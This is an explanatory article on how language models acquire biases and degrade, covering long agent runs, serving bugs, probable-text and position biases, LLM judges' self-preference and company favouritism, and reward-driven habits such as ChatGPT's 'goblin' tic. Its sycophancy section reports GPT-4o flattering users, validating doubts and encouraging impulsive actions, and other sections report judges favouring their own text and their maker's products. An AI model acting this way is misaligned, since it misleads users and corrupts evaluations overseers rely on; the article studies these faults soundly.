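# Biases and degradation in language models that are trained or run for long periods

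## What counts as bias, brittleness and degradation

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Training can leave a model with lasting biases and weaknesses. A model can also get worse within a single long conversation or task, even though its weights do not change. These two kinds of fault have different causes, but people describe both with the same loose words, such as "degraded", "drifted" or "dumber". The terms need careful definitions because much of the public argument over whether AI models decline with time rests on comparisons that could not have shown a decline.

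### Where time can act

Training starts with pretraining, its longest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers can later resume the process on new text, which is called continued pretraining.

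Fine-tuning is shorter than pretraining and shapes how the model answers, usually by training it on examples of good replies. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a newsletter essay from AI as Normal Technology, a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, while fine-tuning is cheap enough to do regularly and can bring out or suppress those capabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a person, another model, or an automatic check such as running the code, and the training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

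After the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing, but its context still changes. The context is the text the model can read when it produces its next words. It grows with every message and includes the model's own earlier output, so a mistake in the third message is part of the input for the fourth. Some products also store notes from one run (one continuous use of a model, from an empty context to the end of the task) and put them into the context of a later one. These notes don't change the weights either.

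Over time, training can change a model's weights, and use can change the text in its context and stored memory. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from the spring of 2026 that showed how much depends on the text alone. Claude Code is a programming agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, reads the results and continues without a person at each step. The model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The software that runs the model was unaffected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

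### The terms

Bias here means any error or preference, not only prejudice, that stays in the same direction when someone repeats the question. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and the June 2023 version answered "composite" almost every time, whatever the number.

Variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next on the same question. Some of it comes from random sampling. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word, then draws one at random, excluding only the least likely words. Two runs with identical weights and context can therefore differ from the first word. The practical way to tell variance from bias is to repeat the question many times. Taking the majority answer removes much of the variance but doesn't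 change the bias. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance rather than bias, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

Brittleness is a large fall in performance after a small change in input, length, training or setting. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a given interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1). The March version got 83.6% right when prompted to reason step by step, but its accuracy was 56.6 percentage points lower without that instruction.

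A model degrades when it becomes less likely to get the next step right as training or a run goes on. For example, an agent has degraded if it gets one command in a hundred wrong in its first hour and one in twenty wrong in its third, but not if it gets one in twenty wrong throughout.

Drift is a gradual change in a model's character, beliefs or goals during a run, whether or not its accuracy falls. For example, a chatbot might dispute a user's conspiracy theory in the first message and endorse it in the two-hundredth, while its arithmetic stays as good as ever. The word is used more loosely in the literature. Chen and colleagues apply it to differences between releases, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies it to changes in behaviour that result from changed weights.

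### What a model that never gets worse looks like

A language model can fail more often on long tasks than on short ones without degrading. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what came before. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, even though the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. The chance of success falls to half at ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Degradation is therefore shown by a fall in p during the task, not by a lower success rate on longer tasks.

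Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model of this kind fitted real results fairly well. He assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task, rather than for each step. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In his February 2026 note *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. If T is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/T)^k). When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is above 1, the failure rate rises as the task goes on, and when k is below 1, it falls. Every model had a k below 1, at around 0.6, and humans had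 a k of about 0.37. On a task four times as long as T, the predicted success rate is 6% with a constant failure rate, 20% with k = 0.6 and 31% with k = 0.37. On a task a quarter as long as T, the order reverses, with 84% success at a constant failure rate and 74% at k = 0.6.

The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't track p within a run. Agents that have survived a while fail less per minute, which looks like the opposite of degradation but may have other causes. Long tasks may contain more easy minutes. Also, if some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the agent fails the unsuitable ones early and the failure rate on the remaining tasks is lower, even if p is constant within each task. Ord stresses that a rival curve fits slightly better and gives very different answers for very short and very long tasks.

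To detect a fall in p, an experiment has to keep the steps alike and vary only their number. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models this way on synthetic tasks that a simulator could check exactly. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each link with a tool. The open model Qwen2.5-72B reached the end in 87% of trials with 8 links. If p were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 76% with 16 links. The model's actual rate was 13%, a larger drop than compounding alone would produce.

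Across all the longer runs in Mittal's study, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of that fall may come from earlier errors rather than degradation, because an agent that carries a wrong account balance forward can do the next sum properly and still report a wrong total. The chance of a correct step given that everything before it was correct is a cleaner measure. The study also has a single author and tested models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Its measured rates are worth keeping, but its projections to real benchmarks do not follow from its own formula. An average per-step reliability of 0.61 gives about a 2% chance of success over 8 steps (0.61^8), but the study projects 42%.

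### Three hard cases

*Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024), published in the medical journal BMJ in December 2024, presented what looked like evidence that chatbots age. The researchers gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test that doctors use to screen for early dementia and on which 26 or more counts as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All five failed a task that involves joining numbers and letters in order, and neither Gemini version could recall any of five words without a hint. The paper concludes that "older" chatbots tend to do worse, and raises the possibility that the six-point gap between the two Gemini versions, which are less than a year apart, indicates rapidly progressing dementia.

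The "older" models in the study were the ones released earlier. Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 are different models with different weights, and there is no reason to think that Gemini 1.0 would have scored any better on the day it came out. (ChatGPT 4 is older than either Gemini and beat both.) Two critics, Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou, objected in a letter that the study did not test any model more than once over time, according to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. Dayan answered that readers had taken the framing too literally. The paper appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which has a tradition of jokes, and it states that its ageing terms serve "solely as a metaphor". But the journal's own press release was titled *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, and Language Log's *Age against the machine* found several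 mass-media outlets repeating the claim with no apparent irony. The scores are decent evidence that chatbots of 2024 were poor at visual puzzles and that newer versions were better than the ones they replaced, but they don't show that any one model declined.

Chen and colleagues' study is harder to classify because it compares versions of what users took to be one product. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On questions about happy numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-3.5's again improved. GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4.

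AI as Normal Technology argued that GPT-4 had not lost an ability to identify primes. The first version of Chen and colleagues' study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology tested 500 composites with no prime factor below 30, and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime while the June version called nearly all of them composite. It concluded that both versions were guessing and that the guess had changed. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their test, and the March version still scored 84.0% on the mixture. That score need not reflect skill at testing primes, because they drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of such composites are even or end in 5. A program that called those composite and everything else prime would also score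 about 84%. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it fits both sets of results and suggests that GPT-4 had little skill at testing primes to lose.

This objection does not apply to the happy-number result, where the June version was worse at the task as posed. That counts as degradation in training if OpenAI made the June version by training the March weights further and this lowered its accuracy. OpenAI did not disclose enough to tell whether this happened, but in neither case did a fixed set of weights get worse through use.

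Users often cannot tell that a model's weights have changed. Kaplan notes that providers update models without renaming them, and cites a 2026 retest of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly queries to 189 access points at ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights, where a user might expect the most stability. Anyone claiming that a model got worse therefore needs to check that it was the same model and that the difference is not noise. To check for noise, Kaplan suggests comparing two samples from a model known to be unchanged, and trusting only differences larger than the one between those samples. By his account, Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave inconsistent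 answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same, because the systems that serve it can fail. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three faults in those systems. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. The second occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and could remove the most probable next word from the candidates.

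Anthropic's own tests missed these faults for weeks, partly because the tests were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Neither training nor the length of a run caused the worse answers, and repairing the servers was enough to restore their quality. Routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. To an individual user, a chat that started well and then stayed bad would therefore look just like degradation within a run. Replaying the same context on a server known to work would show whether the server or the length of the run was the cause.

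## Biases toward certain kinds of information

Unlike server faults, biases that training puts into a model's weights are present in every run. Many of them favour one kind of information over another, such as likely sentences over unlikely ones, the start of a document over its middle, bad news over good, or the model's own prose over someone else's. Researchers found most of these biases in models released between 2022 and 2024. Some have since faded, one has reversed and one has grown.

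### Probable text

The bias with the clearest explanation comes from pretraining. A model trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the right answer looks like internet text, even in a task where an answer's likelihood has no bearing on whether it is correct. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with 11 tasks, most of them solvable by a simple procedure.

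One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 13 takes the same steps for any sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a likely one, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It put a reversed list of words back in order 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. When it had to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, it succeeded 83% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 2% of the time when it wasn't.

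The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, but people who write about ciphers online mostly use shifts of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and under 3% on all the others. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, so it had probably learned something closer to the general procedure, but it was still most accurate on a shift of 13.

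McCoy and colleagues explain all this with Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for a given input, a model has to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the input, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits a given cipher message, so the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer and the second should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero or one, so wrong answers keep some probability and the second factor can affect the result.

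In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence stating that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and it decoded "chanted" as "changed". The two words differ by one letter, both in English and in the cipher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the original was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed", but that "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Weighting each probability by how common the word is gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so "changed" gets about 85% of the probability. On sentences designed to elicit this kind of error, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more common wording more often than the correct one.

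These errors are in the same direction, so they are bias rather than variance. The same tendency presumably helps a model understand a misspelt question, where the more likely reading is usually right.

McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts and claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group repeated part of the work on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early example of a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

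o1-preview still handled some common tasks better than rare ones, but the original tests were too easy to show this clearly. It got nearly everything right on both the common and rare versions, so the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. The model also used far more hidden reasoning to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, even though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% and 100%).

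Reasoning may not remove the bias, because the model also generates its reasoning as text and is biased toward likely wording there too. McCoy and colleagues add that if o1 chooses among several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. They suggest giving such work to a component that makes no probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs Python code. An agent that writes and runs a ten-line decoding program will get "chanted" right, as long as it copies the program's output accurately.

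### The start and end of the context

Language models can be worse at using information in the middle of their context than at the beginning or end. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested this by giving models a question with 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer, and varying that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it came tenth. It answered 56% correctly with no documents, so including the answer in the tenth document didn't improve its accuracy. Longer contexts also reduce accuracy, but the total length was the same for each position, so length doesn't explain these differences.

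Two factors make it plausible that language models favor information at the beginning and end of a text over information in the middle. A model processes each word with access only to the words before it, so the opening can influence the processing of everything that follows, while the last words can influence very little. In ordinary prose, however, the most recent words are usually the best guide to the next one, so pretraining may teach the model to weight them heavily. Material in the middle has neither advantage. These factors don't determine how large the bias is, and a developer can train against it by putting the needed facts in the middle of long training examples.

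A model comparing two answers may favor the one it reads first, or the one it reads second, regardless of content. Testers can check for this by showing the model each pair in both orders and counting a verdict only if it picks the same answer both times.

### Stories retold in chains

When ChatGPT shortened stories, it favoured the same kinds of detail that people do. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found this in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, using a method that psychologists have long used to study rumours. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person sees only the retelling, and so on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people with ChatGPT and used stories from earlier experiments on humans. Negative, threatening and social information (who did what to whom) survived better than other content, as did details that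 fitted gender stereotypes. They took this as a sign that such content is widespread in the training text.

A preference of this kind can be too small to notice in one summary and still dominate after several, even if it doesn't get stronger. If each retelling keeps a negative detail with probability 0.9 and a positive one with probability 0.8, the ratio of their survival rates is 9 to 8 after one retelling. After ten, 35% of the negative details and 11% of the positive ones remain, a ratio of more than 3 to 1.

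*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts down such chains. It found that texts can move toward an "attractor", a level at which retelling leaves a text unchanged on average. Texts above or below that level tend to move toward it. In the simplest case, each retelling closes a fixed fraction s of the distance to the attractor, so a text that starts at distance d is at distance d(1 − s)^n after n retellings. With s at 0.2, ten retellings remove 89% of the original distance, so two texts that began far apart end up much alike. Unlike a steady push toward the negative, an attractor could bring a cheerful story and a grim one to the same mildly positive level. The experiments varied the model, its size and the instructions because each might change that level.

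The instructions complicate the whole method, because a model told to be accurate and a model told to be brief will drop different things. Part of what looks like the model's own preference may therefore be an effect of the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports chains of 15 retellings with GPT-3.5 under three sets of instructions, one of which removed every instruction to be accurate and left little more than "relay the message". That control isolates the model's own tendency better than a request for a summary can. The content bias that Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported is therefore best read as a finding about what ChatGPT kept when it had to condense. Their finding also comes from a 2023 model, and the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

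### Machine-written text and a model's own text

A model may prefer text because a machine wrote it, or because the model wrote it itself. Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested the first preference in *AI–AI bias* by asking models to choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The items were consumer products, scientific papers (represented by their abstracts) and films. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description, and did so more often than human raters did. The comparison with human raters matters because machine-written descriptions might simply be better, in which case preferring them would be good judgement. If models come to screen job applications or make purchases, such a bias would put people who write their own text at a disadvantage.

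The second preference matters most where models act as judges. Developers use them to grade other models' answers, both for public rankings and for the scores in reinforcement learning. Measuring a judge's bias toward itself requires an outside standard of quality. Suppose a judge picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons. If careful human graders pick the judge's answers in 60% of them, the bias is 10 percentage points. If the graders also pick them 70% of the time, there is no sign of bias, because the judge's answers were better. Stronger models do write better answers, so anyone who claims that they favour themselves more has to account for the difference in quality.

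Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, their preference for it also grew. The preference could also arise without recognition. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability, so a judge that leans toward likely text, as GPT-4 did with the ciphers, would lean toward its own writing.

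Some self-preference depends on which company a model is identified with, rather than on style. techtrenches.dev's *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes an experiment from September 2025 in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated job candidates, security tools and medical chatbots. Each model gave higher ratings to options connected with the company that made it. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's product, its preference moved to the competitor. The effects were large in 11 of 12 conditions. This is a second-hand account on a blog, but the design is strong because the weights stayed the same and only the label changed. Training had left the models with a tendency to favor their own company, and a line in the context was enough to change which company that was. Removing company names from the material would deal with this form of the bias, but not with a preference for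 familiar wording.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models in 2026 and found that more advanced models were no fairer when judging other models' work and could be less fair.

### Human-like errors of judgement

Psychologists have catalogued many cognitive biases, in which factors that should not matter shift people's judgements. In anchoring, for example, seeing an irrelevant number moves a person's later estimate toward it. Malberg and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built tests for 30 such biases and ran them on 20 models. The basic method is to ask a question in two versions that differ only in the feature being tested, such as the presence of an anchor, and measure how far the answer moves. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

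A count of this kind combines preferences with beliefs, which Bini and colleagues test separately in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (January 2026). Choosing between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $110 is a matter of preference, so a cautious person who takes the $50 has made no mistake. The chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease is a matter of belief, and it has a right answer given the test's error rates and how common the disease is. As models became larger and more advanced, their answers to preference tasks became more like people's. On belief tasks, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer.

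A likely reason is that training can correct an error only where someone can identify it. Models learn from human-written text and human ratings, and a human-like attitude to risk cannot be marked wrong in the way an incorrect probability can. The term "human-like bias" therefore covers some behaviours that should diminish as models improve and others that may not, and it is often unclear whether the others need fixing.

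The improvement on belief tasks is uneven across models. *Latent Coherence* (2026), from October 2026, tested seven of them against the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of a strike, an 80% chance that a delivery is late if there is a strike, and a 10% chance that it is late otherwise. These answers imply a 38% chance of a late delivery (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). If the model answers 50% when asked directly, the 12-point gap shows that at least one of its four answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the true chances. For two of the models, the average gap was within about 2 points.

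The other models' inconsistencies persisted when the wording changed, so on any single question they behave like bias. Across questions, however, they had no common direction, so no fixed correction can remove them. This also counts against a shared human-like heuristic, which should push the models the same way, and *Latent Coherence* attributes the errors to each model's own training. The size of the difference is still a useful warning, because within every model the answers with a large difference had two to five times the error of the coherent ones. This evidence is limited because each model answered most prompts only once.

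### Which findings still hold

Nearly all the original experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on November 2, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original set-ups for 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers. The models varied in size, included some with open weights and some without, and were released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the effect by release date and used it to estimate the effect at September 30, 2026.

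They express that value as a relative effect size:

e = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, 0 means it has gone, and a negative value means it has reversed. A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. For example, if a bias made a difference of 20 percentage points in the original paper and makes a difference of 3 points now, e is 3/20, or 0.15, and the finding has expired.

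By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. Most had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. A habit of overcomplicating simple mathematical problems faded fastest, about a month and a half after the finding was published, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. A tendency to describe Black women disproportionately often as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

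The findings that no longer hold are mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or getting arithmetic wrong in an unusual number base, while those that persist or have strengthened mostly concern preference and judgement. Bini and colleagues drew a similar division, and Queen and Zou reached it from a different set of tests.

For the biases toward kinds of information, the results are mixed:

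| Bias | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Trouble finding facts in the middle of a long context | Expired (Queen and Zou) |
| Preference for machine-written abstracts | Expired, with the fitted trend now in the opposite direction (Queen and Zou) |
| Judges' preference for longer answers | Weakened (Queen and Zou) |
| Judges' preference for their own text | Strengthened (Queen and Zou) |
| Advantage of probable text | Still large in o1-preview in 2024 (McCoy and colleagues) |

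The second and fourth rows need not contradict each other, because a model can favour its own text without favouring machine-written text in general. If the retest reused abstracts that older models had written, the new models were comparing dated machine prose with human prose, and they may not favour the style of either unrelated models or their own predecessors. The growth in self-preference agrees with the finding of Yang and colleagues, which UA.News describes as a preference by models for their own texts over those by people and by other models.

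The other two findings that strengthened are that models praise what the user already prefers, a habit that reward can create, and that they are bad at producing random numbers. The second may be related to the preference for probable text, since a model asked for a random number should give every number in the range an equal chance, but some numbers are far more common than others in human writing. The cipher result showed a gap of 45 points in o1-preview, about 1.2 times GPT-4's 38, so by this measure it would have counted as undiminished in late 2024, though o1-preview is only one model and is now old.

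Queen and Zou's study has not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks journal delays would have made its results stale before publication. He cites an April 2026 paper that drew general conclusions about AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. He has a point about speed, but outside critics do catch real errors in this field, as they did with Chen and colleagues' prime-number test.

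The verdicts also rest on fitted trends, so a finding can be labeled expired while the effect stays strong in some models. A trend line can also suggest a reversal that has not happened, because a straight line fitted to an effect that falls quickly to zero and stays there will end below zero. The reversed preference for machine-written abstracts therefore needs to be checked directly in the newest models before anyone relies on it. Because e is a ratio, it does not show an effect's absolute size. An effect that falls from 60 points to 12 counts as expired, while one that falls from 10 to 9 counts as persisting, even though the first is still larger.

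A more serious problem is that a model can pass an old test and still have the bias the test was designed to detect. In the original versions of McCoy and colleagues' tests, o1-preview seemed to have no trouble with rare tasks, but it did have trouble in harder versions. Some of the 22 expired findings could also reappear in harder tests. In addition, widely cited test questions have years to end up in training text. Labeling a finding as expired is therefore good evidence that new models can handle problems of the original difficulty, but weaker evidence that the underlying bias is gone from their weights.

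Newer language models fabricate fewer references than older ones. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented one. But Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, said in a report summarised by UA.News that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models and many of them use older ones.

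## Habits strengthened by repeated reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the kinds of preference that persist in new models. It makes any trait that the higher-scoring answers share more likely, even if the developer never meant to reward it.

### How a small advantage grows

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model. They pick a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage of training, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why chatbots repeat themselves, write the goal of training as maximising

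average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π stands for the new model's probabilities and π_ref for the reference model's. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the probability of an output y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for y. If one output's reward is higher than another's by Δr, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(Δr/β).

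Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers containing a certain phrase score slightly higher, so that Δr/β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.65. If the phrase was in 1% of answers before, it is now in about 1.6%, a change hardly anyone would notice. If the developer takes the new model as the reference and trains again with the same reward, the odds are multiplied by 1.65 again. After five rounds in total, the odds are about 12 times their original value, and the phrase is in 11% of answers. After ten rounds, it is in 60%.

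The effect compounds only if the reference model is updated. If it stays fixed, longer training just brings the model closer to the same optimum, and the odds never rise by more than a factor of 1.65. So a habit can keep growing from one release to the next only if each model is trained on the previous one's outputs or starts from its weights. Weakening the penalty by halving β raises the factor in this example from 1.65 to 2.72. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, and the model keeps some variety only because training stops before reaching that optimum.

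### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of an accidental habit in a deployed model is the overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces it to the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

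Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the rate per response was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. The instruction itself caused some of that gap, because a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors regardless of its training.

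OpenAI then compared answers to the same task, written during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (That figure is the share of datasets with an advantage, not the size of the advantage.)

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the habit did not stay there. As mentions rose during training under Nerdy, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This is what one would expect if training had multiplied the odds of the words by a similar factor everywhere, starting from a much lower rate in ordinary answers. OpenAI describes a loop that could then carry the habit further:

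1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic even more readily.

A habit can compound through the fourth step. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

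OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit remained in the weights even without the personality. For Codex, its programming agent, OpenAI added an instruction to the context. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it forbids talk of these and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

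OpenAI's post reports no experiment that repeated the training with only the Nerdy reward removed. The evidence for the causal explanation is therefore the score comparison and the matching rise in the two conditions, both of which fit it well. It is less clear how much the fine-tuning loop added to the reward's effect.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

An earlier case had more serious effects. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. This was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

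OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

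Rewards of this kind are added together, so a new one can reverse the direction of training even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.6 higher on user ratings (thumbs up or down). Training on the primary reward alone makes flattery less likely. If the developer weights the primary reward at 0.6 and the user ratings at 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher overall (0.24 − 0.18), and training makes flattery more likely.

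OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight. These user trials were poorly suited to detecting a fault in the reward because they drew partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals, and a model that has learned to please users will do well on those.

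OpenAI's early diagnosis doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes, but it shows how quickly such a habit can appear. The goblin habit grew over several releases, whereas a single update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Restoring the old weights reversed that change.

### The pull toward typical text

Reward can also make a model's answers less varied. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a chatbot may tell the one about the mugging every time. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward as

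r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

plus noise, where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the raters' taste for text that the reference model finds probable. Putting this reward into the earlier formula makes the probability of an answer proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less so. If the reference model produces one of two equally good jokes three times as often as the other, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 when γ is 2 and 27 to 1 when γ is 3. Quality can still outweigh this effect when one answer is clearly better, but when many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the trained model favors the more typical ones.

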